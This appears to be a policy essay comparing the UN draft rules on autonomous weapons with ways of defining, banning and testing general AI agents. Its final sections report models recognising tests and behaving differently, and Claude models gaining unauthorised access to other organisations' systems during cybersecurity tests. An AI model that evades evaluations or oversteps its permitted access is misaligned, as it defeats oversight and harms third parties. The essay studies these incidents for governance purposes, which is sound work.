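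Defining systems by their autonomy is closest to the UN approach. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang define five levels by the role left to the user. At level 1 the user directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user and the agent share the planning and the work. At level 3 the agent takes the lead and consults the user for expertise or preferences. At level 4 the agent asks only for approval, such as before a risky step. At level 5 the user only watches and can switch the agent off.

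The levels define autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. An inspector can apply them easily by checking when the software pauses for user input, but a system's level is also easy to change. A user who turns off a confirmation box may move an agent from level 4 to level 5 without altering the model, and a developer who adds a box that everyone clicks through can move it back down. The same problem arises with the operator who approves every target.

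Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, is much harder to disguise with a change of settings. For a standard language model, engineers estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) that process each token, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A developer can work this out before training begins, when there is nothing yet to test. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 of 2025 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26.

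Training compute is a poor measure of what a system can do, as the Chinese company DeepSeek's models show. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters per token. That gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. A month later the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. Training compute also leaves out everything that happens after training, so it is the same whether a thousand copies work together for a week or one copy answers a single question.

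Defining the covered systems by measured capability would track the danger more directly, but a developer would not know whether the rules applied until somebody had tested the finished model. Even then, an easy improvement to the surrounding software could change whether they applied.

Access to tools raises a difficulty that the phrase "capable of" also raises in Geneva. A short program can turn a chatbot's model into an agent, so a rule that covers every model capable of acting without supervision would cover almost every strong model, including those used only for conversation. If the rule covers only products that already have tools, a company can sell the model without tools and let the customer add them. The AI Act partly avoids this choice by having separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems built with them. A rule on agents would probably need the same division,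 because the developer knows what the model can do and the business that deploys it knows what the model is connected to.

Some proposals classify systems by a combination of properties. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from systems that have high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence together. This test leaves out the spam filter, which has only autonomy, and most narrow scientific software. But a developer could keep a system out of the most restricted class by holding any one of the three properties just below its threshold. Paragraph 25 has the same weakness because it joins three verbs with "and".

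### Three systems under two definitions

Consider three systems. The first is a chatbot that searches the web before it answers. The second is a coding agent that spends a day rewriting a company's software while its owner is away. The third is a team of two hundred agents that handles claims for an insurer. Some read the claims, others compare them with the policies or look for fraud, and the rest send payments. Employees see only claims above $10,000. The chatbot and the coding agent use the same frontier model, but the insurer bought cheap, weaker models because each agent's job is simple.

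| System | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Aguirre's three properties |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | Level 1: the user directs each exchange | Two: generality and intelligence |
| Coding agent, unattended for a day | Level 4 if it must ask before releasing the code, otherwise level 5 | All three, or two if only the product's purpose counts towards generality |
| Team of claims agents | Level 4 for large claims, level 5 for the rest | One: autonomy |

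The two definitions put the chatbot and the claims team in opposite order. The chatbot is at the bottom of the scale for level of autonomy, and the claims team is near the top. The chatbot is closer to the dangerous class by Aguirre's count, because the model behind it is so capable. Both results are reasonable, since the claims team can wrongly refuse thousands of people before anyone notices and the chatbot could give a malicious user expert help. A drafter therefore has to decide which kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent before choosing the definition.

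The coding agent is the easiest case, since it scores high under both. Its entry in the last column is uncertain because the assessment could cover either the product as sold or the underlying model. The company sells the agent for programming, but the model can also write contracts and plan experiments. If the rule followed the chair's reading of "capable of", the sales description would not matter and the agent would have all three properties.

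Sari's question about "operating together" applies to the claims team. Each agent does a small task and passes the result on, so an inspector looking at one agent at a time might see nothing more autonomous than a form-checker. Only the whole chain decides a claim and pays it. The agents may also change from hour to hour as the software starts new copies, so the insurer could not give a regulator a fixed list of them. It would make more sense to define the system by the process, from the arrival of a claim to the payment, and to hold the insurer responsible for whatever runs inside it. Training compute does not help here because it measures the models, not the chain.

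### How broad the definition can be

Systems can be misclassified in many ways, and one left out by mistake escapes both the conditions and the ban, so a drafter might prefer to cover too much. A two-tier rule makes this easier to accept because a system included by mistake has to meet some conditions but is not automatically prohibited. Harpy, for example, falls within the UN definition, and an army may still use it lawfully against enemy radars. Sari writes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the two-tier structure would be incoherent if every system within the definition were unlawful.

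The case for a broad definition is stronger for AI than for weapons. France's delegate told the group that humanitarian law would still apply to the use of a system outside paragraph 25. An AI agent outside the definition would still be subject to laws on fraud, negligence and computer crime, but no general body of law covers how to run such agents safely.

But regulating a class of systems amounts to banning it if none of them can meet the conditions. Sari found this risk in the June draft, which called for a human to assess the legal obligations. If this meant a person had to make every legal judgement, no LAWS could comply, because a weapon that selects its own target identifies the particular object only after launch. He argued for a milder reading, in which a human is responsible for the assessment but need not perform all of it. The coding agent may take thousands of steps in a day,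 so a rule that required a person to approve each action by an AI agent would leave it legal but unusable for the purpose people bought it for.

The number of systems also limits how well the weapons model applies to AI agents. An army buys a fairly small number of weapon types and already has lawyers and test ranges, but a small business can set up an agent in an afternoon. A definition based on autonomy alone would give the same duties to a florist's ordering agent and to the claims team. Either most owners would ignore the rule or a regulator would receive more paperwork than it could read. In both cases, the dangerous systems would be harder to find.

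Governments and companies may also doubt that systems permitted today will stay permitted. Sari reports that some delegations wanted the narrower "and" because they feared that a broad definition would lead to weapons that armies already use lawfully being prohibited or regulated. A later conference could ban more of the covered systems without changing the definition, so telling these delegations that coverage is not a ban does not answer their fear. An AI company that expected its main product to be banned next would have the same reason to fight over scope.

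Aguirre's proposal reduces the burden by placing more duties on systems that are strong in more of the three properties. Systems strong in one would face few requirements, those strong in two would need registration and a safety case (a documented argument that the risks are acceptably low), and those strong in all three would need approval before training. This would spare the florist, but it would also put the insurer's claims team in the group with the lightest duties, even though that system makes more decisions about people's money than the other two.

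## Choosing the test that separates banned systems from regulated ones

After defining which systems the rule covers, the drafter needs a test for deciding which of them to ban. The test in the UN text can be short because humanitarian law supplies most of its content. No comparable body of law exists for general AI agents, so a drafter would have to find the content of the test elsewhere.

### How the UN text borrows its standard

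Suppose an army asks its lawyer whether it may release a drone that can miss its target by up to 300 metres. The UN text doesn't set a permitted error. The lawyer has to find out what lies within 300 metres of the likely targets, who might be there and how much military value the attack has, because under humanitarian law, whether the attack is lawful depends on those facts. The drone may be lawful over open sea and unlawful beside a hospital. "Cannot be controlled" therefore comes to mean "cannot be kept within the law where the army wants to use it", and control needs no separate definition.

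The drafters tried a separate control test. According to Digital Watch, the version of 8 November 2024 prohibited the use of LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025, human control appeared only among the conditions for regulated systems. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2026) records that participants in a January 2026 consultation still called for a ban on systems that do not allow meaningful human control. Under the 2024 wording, someone would have had to decide how much control was enough, separately from whether the attack was lawful.

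Humanitarian law gives the test an agreed harm, a fixed setting and someone responsible for the outcome. Governments that disagree about much else in Geneva accept that armies must not target civilians or cause civilian deaths that are excessive for the military gain. The rules apply to attacks in armed conflict, so a reviewer knows what kind of situation to consider. Under the December draft of the GGE on LAWS, responsibility stays with people and states.

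### The objection that this standard bans almost nothing

A ban that takes its test from existing law can prohibit only what that law already prohibits. Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that the principle of distinction cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future autonomous weapons.

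He starts from the premise that distinction, the duty to tell soldiers from civilians, mainly governs attacks. Rifles and bombs cannot tell them apart, yet both are lawful because the duty falls on the people who use them. Proportionality also permits some attacks that the commander expects to kill civilians. So a machine's occasional targeting errors limit where a commander may use it but do not make it unlawful.

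Wood applies this reasoning to a hard case. An enemy headquarters in a city has five to ten civilians inside, and a few dozen people work in the office building next door. He assumes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the headquarters, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and rifles less well. The drone will probably shoot three to five civilians because it will mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

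A critic would say that the bomb kills the cleaners as bystanders, while the drone targets them, which the principle of distinction forbids. Wood replies that a drone cannot attack anyone in the legal sense, because it carries out a process that the commander started and directed at a military headquarters. If the bomb is lawful, the drone is too, and the duty to minimise civilian harm obliges the commander to prefer the drone.

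The example is persuasive partly because the alternative is a bomb that kills everyone. If the attacker could send soldiers who would recognise a mop, the same duty might count against using the drone. But that would be a judgement about one attack, so it would not support a blanket ban.

Wood treats unpredictability the same way. The less a commander can foresee, the fewer missions the weapon suits, though some may remain. He also thinks critics exaggerate the problem of surrender. The law protects a soldier who clearly shows that he intends to surrender, for example by laying down his weapon and raising his hands, and Wood says software can reliably recognise such gestures.

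### The ICRC's case for a specific ban

Wood and the ICRC disagree about what counts as an attack. Wood sees a single attack, launched by the commander, while the ICRC treats each strike on a particular person or object as an attack that begins at activation, and requires every possible strike to be lawful. On the ICRC's view, the commander in Wood's example must be satisfied beforehand that the drone will not fire on a cleaner, and he already expects that it will. Comparing the drone's expected death toll with the bomb's is therefore not enough. The ICRC doubts that any stored target profile for people could meet this requirement, because human behaviour in war varies too much.

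The ICRC also reads the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons strictly, as requiring that a weapon be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. An army that buys drones for street fighting could not defend them by showing that they could be used lawfully in an empty desert. The ICRC would probably count complex swarms as indiscriminate too, because their behaviour can emerge from interactions that no commander could anticipate.

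Even if Wood is right about existing law, states can ban a class of weapon without proving that every use is unlawful. A mine in a fenced and guarded field might never hurt a civilian, but most states banned anti-personnel mines after seeing how armies used them. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 outlawed certain exploding bullets. The ICRC wants a similar ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

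Other supporters of that ban give reasons that do not depend on distinction. Stop Killer Robots argues that developers can reduce algorithmic bias but never eliminate it, and that a specific ban would remove the possibility of biased automated killing. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line, according to AsiaOne's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

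A specific ban is easier to apply than a borrowed standard because a reviewer mainly has to check whether the target profile describes a person. But it is harder to negotiate, because governments have to accept a new prohibition on its own merits. Both methods have precedents. Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute concludes from past arms control that a prohibition does not need a clearly defined class of weapons.

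### Looking for an equivalent for general AI agents

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to apply the UN text's two tiers to general AI agents, so the comparison below is new. Some related work goes in the opposite direction, from AI rules to weapons. In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), Human Rights Watch used earlier law and principles, including general AI principles, as models for a weapons treaty. A side event that UNODA listed for September 2026 compared the European Union's and South Korea's AI laws to see what they implied for human control in the weapons talks.

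The gap may exist partly because general AI seems so unlike a weapon. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in 2022 that AI differs from landmines and missiles because it has countless civilian uses. It thought a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible but saw potential for prohibiting or regulating specific uses.

People who want to prohibit some general AI systems have suggested banning systems that escape human control, systems with particular dangerous capabilities, fully autonomous agents, or superintelligence.

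### Systems that people cannot control

A control test is closest to the popular summary of the weapons rule. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched in September 2025, includes such a test among its examples. Its "termination principle", based on 2018 guidelines, would prohibit developing AI systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing meaningful control of them.

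The best argument for this test is that control protects people against mistakes they did not foresee. A developer who can stop and change an agent can correct a wrong goal or a security hole after discovering it. Once nobody can stop the agent, the same fault may be permanent. The test also does not require the drafter to guess which ability will be dangerous.

Control is hard to define without a law that specifies its purpose. If it means a working off switch, a coding agent that works overnight passes the test, even though an agent with the right password can delete a customer database while its owner is asleep, before anyone reads the alert.

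The off-switch reading also covers harmless systems. Engineers cannot immediately stop the software on a space probe near Saturn, because a radio signal takes more than an hour to get there. And once a developer has published an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can shut down every copy, even if the model is weak.

If control means that a person makes the important judgements, the test covers far more systems. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) applies the UN requirement of human judgement and control to military agents built on language models. Such an agent might combine drone footage, intercepted calls and patrol reports into a picture of the battlefield. An officer still chooses what to attack, but the agent has already selected and interpreted the information the officer uses.

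The paper argues that the features that make these agents attractive, such as initiative and interpretation, also make human judgement ineffective wherever the agents operate. It concludes that, under current and foreseeable conditions, armies cannot justify using some of these agents, particularly for data fusion and battle management in lethal contexts.

That conclusion relies on a commander's duty to judge whether an attack is lawful. Without such a duty, the same reasoning would count against a law firm's research agent, which the firm bought to avoid reading every document itself. A control test could therefore ban almost no useful agents or almost all of them, depending on how people interpret it.

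### Named dangerous capabilities

Most of the Global Call's other examples name a particular danger. More than 300 prominent people, including 15 recipients of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award, have signed the call for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The call does not endorse any specific red line, but its website gives examples of red lines on uses, such as handing nuclear launch authority to AI, and on behaviours, which the campaign explains as what AI systems can do. The examples on behaviours include helping to develop weapons of mass destruction and self-replicating without explicit human authorisation.

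A list lets governments agree on one danger while they are still arguing about the others. They can also base parts of it on existing treaties, since governments that have joined the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions already agree that those weapons are unacceptable.

The organisers report that their workshops independently identified the same six areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a follow-up from one of the organisations behind the campaign, also has chapters on AI control of critical infrastructure and on human rights.

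Borrowing a test from the weapons conventions is also difficult. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine. Under the same test, an AI model that can help design the vaccine would be legal because it too has a peaceful justification, even though an attacker could use it to make the virus more dangerous. A ban on the capability itself would stop the attacker but could also stop the vaccine work.

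Whether a model has a given capability can depend on other people's behaviour. The campaign's cyber example includes finding and exploiting unknown software flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". If software companies dismissed half their security engineers, patching could slow enough for an unchanged model to meet that description.

The test can also apply either to what a system is able to do or to what it actually does. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) describes red lines as boundaries that AI systems must not cross, which suggests a rule about conduct. A coding agent that can copy files and start programs on other machines has much of what it needs to copy itself. Banning that ability would ban many useful coding agents, but if the rule bans only the act, a regulator may not find out until a copy is already running.

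As a middle course, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, would require developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A model could then keep a dangerous ability if its developer showed that the model would not use it. This would prohibit fewer useful systems than banning the ability, but it depends heavily on how well anyone can measure what an agent will do.

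### Full autonomy or agency

Some researchers object to how much an AI system decides for itself, whatever its abilities. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face rank systems by this measure. At the bottom, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses between fixed paths, calls tools, and decides when to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code.

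Mitchell and her colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People found the error by comparing different warning systems, but an autonomous system with authority to respond might have started a war.

A regulator can apply this test to a system's design without predicting what the system will learn to do. But the test could also ban ordinary coding agents, which now routinely write and run code. Mitchell and her colleagues are concerned with code that goes beyond the limits developers have set, so the ban might not cover an agent confined to a test environment. In that case, confinement would mostly determine whether an agent is banned, and a drafter could regulate confinement directly.

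If risk grows gradually with autonomy, there is also no clear reason to start the ban at the top of the scale rather than one step lower. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues for regulating agents according to how autonomously they operate. This suits a gradual risk better than a ban does, because regulation can add duties as autonomy increases.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), propose building AI without agency. Their "Scientist AI" has one part that produces theories to explain data and another that uses the theories to answer questions, and both take account of uncertainty. If someone asked whether a molecule will bind to a protein, the system would estimate the probability, but it would not plan an experiment to make the answer come true. Because it would have no goal to pursue, it should have no reason to deceive its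 users or avoid being switched off.

Bengio and colleagues present this as a research programme, so a law against agents would go further than they do. They also suggest using the system as a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the software would block the action if the probability was too high. This guardrail would be unnecessary if a law banned all agents, but a law that permitted agents would need another test to decide which ones were acceptable.

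A ban on full autonomy would also be stricter on office software than the UN text is on weapons. Under that text, an army may use a drone that selects and attacks targets without anyone's approval as long as the attacks are lawful, but under the ban a company might not be allowed to leave its coding agent running overnight. Supporters could reply that a general agent may eventually do more damage than a drone, but that concern is about highly capable agents, which autonomy alone does not identify.

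### Superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence would not cover today's agents, at least in principle. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for prohibiting its development until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and strong public support. The signatories are concerned about AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

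The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty with the same aim, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its preamble warns that developing superintelligence would lead to "the deaths of all people".

If MIRI is right, governments cannot wait for an accident and tighten the rules afterwards. The ICRC uses a milder form of this argument when it praises bans adopted before armies had widely used a weapon, such as the ban on blinding lasers. States could describe a blinding laser by what it was designed to do, but nobody knows in advance exactly which AI design will produce superintelligence. A test that requires proof of superhuman performance may come too late, so the ban has to apply to something that happens earlier.

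*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Aaron Scher, 2025) draws on MIRI's research to propose an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large-scale training and restrict research. Scher acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

A more detailed agreement that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that DeepSeek's V3 model already exceeds. A ban on superintelligence could therefore stop companies from training models much weaker than the ones people use now. Supporters accept this as a safety margin. Opponents can reply that the agreement is really a ban on large models, which needs a separate justification.

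### How the candidates compare with the weapons standard

The table compares each candidate with the features that humanitarian law gives the UN prohibitions.

| Test for the ban | Agreed harm | Fixed setting | Person who answers for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of humanitarian law (UN text) | Yes | Armed conflict | Commander, with the state also responsible |
| Loss of human control | Only if the system then causes harm | None | Developer or operator, if the law names one |
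| Named dangerous capabilities | Yes for weapons of mass destruction, less clear for cyber skills | Only for some uses, such as nuclear command | Developer, under the IDAIS approach |
| Full autonomy or agency | No, since autonomy can be harmless | None | Developer, deployer or user |
| Superintelligence | Extinction is an agreed harm, but its likelihood is disputed | None | Developer, while people can still enforce the law |

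The superintelligence row shows that governments have to agree both that an outcome is bad and that the banned system is likely to cause it. Few people would defend human extinction, but many doubt that superintelligence would lead to it. In Geneva, by contrast, delegates do not need to predict how AI will develop to see that a drone attacking trucks over a busy town could kill civilians.

The hardest gap to fill is probably that general-purpose agents have no fixed setting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that such agents may behave unexpectedly when people use them in unanticipated contexts. The UN clause on effects depends on what a commander can anticipate and limit in particular circumstances. To meet that test for a general agent, a developer would need to consider every job any customer might give it, and could not honestly claim to have done so.

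A drafter could avoid this problem by borrowing the standard from the law that governs each activity, such as aviation law for an agent that helps fly aircraft or insurance law for a team of agents that handles claims. The rule would ban an agent from an activity if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as that law requires. This is the closest civilian equivalent to the UN prohibition, and it would work reasonably well for the claims team because insurance law already covers wrongful refusals in some detail.

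But such a rule would limit uses one at a time, so it would do little about the general abilities that worry supporters of a capability limit. An agent that copied itself to rented computers might not break any aviation or insurance rule, and the person who rented the computers might have done so lawfully.

Making a person answerable for the outcome would be easier, because a law can name the developer or the business that deploys the agent. But naming someone does not enable them to foresee what the agent will do. Wood traces every shot in his example back to the commander partly because the drone is unsophisticated and predictable. That reasoning is less convincing for a general agent that has chosen thousands of its own steps. Even a clear rule is also hard to enforce against an anonymous person running a model with public weights.

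A ban on named capabilities comes closest to the weapons standard where a treaty already condemns the harm, as with biological and chemical weapons. A ban on superintelligence is more like the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, because governments would have to accept it on its own merits. Governments have not yet accepted the ICRC's proposal, even though delegates can easily picture the weapons and already recognise the harm.

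## Measuring whether an AI agent passes the test

Whatever test the ban uses, an inspector needs a way to find out whether a particular system meets it. Sometimes reading the design is enough, as with a weapon whose stored target profile describes a person. But if the ban depends on what a system can do, or on how often it goes wrong, the inspector has to run trials and decide how far to trust the results.

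### How armies test autonomous weapons

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic environments, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The department also wants confidence that the weapon will complete its attacks within a set time and area.

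Suppose an army wants to buy a drone that attacks tanks. The testers first write down the task, which is to dive on three listed types of tank and leave everything else alone. Next they describe the environment: open farmland, by day or night, on flights of up to an hour, with an enemy who may jam the radio. Then they run trials that vary what the drone could meet there, such as smoke, rain, camouflage nets, inflatable decoys, a combine harvester and a school bus. Every trial has a clear result, because the drone hits a tank, something else or nothing. Crashing thousands of drones would cost too much, so most trials run the software in a simulator, and a smaller number of real flights check that the simulator is accurate.

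The results apply only to that task and that environment. If the army later sends the drone into a city, the farmland trials are poor evidence of what it will do there.

"Sufficient confidence" doesn't specify a number of trials. The directive used to say that testing would "ensure" these results. Paul Scharre, annotating the new version for CNAS (2023), called the change a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no finite number of trials can guarantee these results. The wording may change again, because President Trump told the Pentagon in June 2026 to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

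### How many clean trials a limit needs

Statistics can supply the missing number. Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of its tasks, and testers run n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

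p ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than this, the tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal version of the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Failures per day at that rate, with a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
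| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 | 1 |

To support a limit of one failure in 10,000 tasks, testers need about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. An agent that does a million tasks a day at the permitted rate will still fail 100 times a day, which an insurer could tolerate if the failures were misfiled letters, but probably not if they were deleted customer databases.

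Many bad systems pass small exams. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested robot skills such as stacking bowls and hanging up a mug, with 100 attempts each, and counted safety aborts, such as when the robot dropped an object or left its workspace. A skill that aborts 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 attempts without an abort. The researchers then ran four borderline skills on 300 more arrangements of the objects. All four completed 96–97% of their tasks, but their abort rates ranged from almost zero to 3–4%, so the success scores did not reflect the difference in safety.

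Strict exams, by contrast, can fail agents that meet the limit. If passing requires 30,000 clean trials, an agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks, a tenth of the failure rate the limit allows, will still fail about one exam in four. A regulator might therefore allow retakes. But an agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each exam, so a developer who submits 14 slightly different versions of it has about an even chance of getting one through. The regulator would also have to count the failed attempts.

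This method is impractical for measuring very rare harms. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model causes some disaster once in 100,000 tasks or once in 200,000. By Kaur's formula, 100,000 trials without a disaster would reduce the odds of the higher rate by only about 40%. Kaur argues that when harms are this rare, regulators should stop asking for larger benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and rely on other kinds of evidence.

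Better-aimed tests can help. In one of Kaur's examples, a team of expert testers would expose a dangerous model 90% of the time and raise a false alarm about a safe one 10% of the time. A single clean result would then cut the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. For a harm that occurs once in a thousand, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark to do the same. Kaur chose these figures for illustration, though, and measuring a real team's rates would require models already known to be dangerous or safe.

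### Why a general agent is harder to test

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the tasks the system will face in use. Both assumptions are doubtful for a general agent.

The drone has one task, while a general agent's tasks depend on what its customers ask for. Testers can sample past requests, but customers ask for different things as they learn what the agent can do. Scoring is also harder. If a coding agent spends a day rewriting a company's software, the program may pass every check and still contain a flaw that nobody finds for months.

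The agent's environment varies by customer, because each customer connects it to their own files, passwords and other software. Testers of the drone can also list most of what matters in advance, since a tank has a fixed shape and the kinds of weather are limited, but nobody has a similar list of everything a person might type. Malicious users also search for requests that make the agent fail. If one request in 10,000 causes a failure, an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly.

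Running the same tasks repeatedly doesn't solve this. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports results for an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand runs of one task may therefore reveal little more than the first few did, and a thousand runs of each of 30 tasks provide far less information than 30,000 independent trials would.

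Some published results lack the figures needed for the calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports an audit of documents in which AI developers gave zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted challenges, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. These counts don't fit the 3/n formula as they stand. The audit covered one selected document per developer, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

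The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in the real world. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, and testers cannot anticipate every way a system might fail. In one study the report cites, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. The report concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

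### Models that recognise a test

Some leading models also behave differently when they recognise a test, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities with contributors from 13 countries. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, saw so many signs of this in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its own tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended). Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that made its diesel cars run differently during emissions tests so that they would pass, but a language model can learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it.

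Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Of 30,000 clean trials, only the 3,000 it did not recognise are evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound on how often it misbehaves rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, there is no bound. In practice, testers don't know how many tests the model recognised, so they cannot make this correction.

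Running more trials of the same kind does not help, but testers could make the trials harder for the agent to tell from real work, for example by replaying genuine customer requests with the names changed. If the agent acts on other people's systems, though, a fully realistic test may put those systems at risk.

### Capability evaluations and time horizons

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when it tries. Testers give it suitable tools and several attempts at a difficult task in a field such as virology or computer security. One genuine success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because better instructions, another tool or another attempt might have worked. The Singapore Consensus therefore treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and judges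 that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

An attacker may not need a reliable model, because one that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. A limit on a dangerous ability would therefore have to count even low success rates, unlike a limit on accidents, which depends on low failure rates.

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to express an agent's general ability as one number. METR first measures how long human experts take to complete each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. It runs an agent six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve has roughly this form:

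P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can work alone.

METR also reports an 80% horizon but not a 99% one, which would require many more tasks, and very short ones. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours, extending the curve gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, and a horizon of about six seconds at one failure in 10,000. The curve is unreliable that far out, but an agent can have a long time horizon and still fail often.

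The time horizon has an intuitive meaning and allows comparisons between models from different companies, so a drafter might still want to use it for a capability limit, such as a ban on agents above 24 hours. But it is least accurate for the strongest models, which are the ones a ban would target. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so that model could have been well below a 24-hour limit or far above it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the same model's horizon by 40%.

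The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) noted in January that even the enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. By May, METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work.

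### The test incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each lasting between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic says the models never went beyond trying to solve the exercise and didn't try to hide what they had done.

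These tests had a stated task and environment, but the description of the environment was false. Finding the incidents took a long time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It later discovered that the search had missed some runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

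A failure rate means very little without the conditions under which it was measured. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is a very low rate, about one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts came from work in which nothing similar could have happened. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of the runs.

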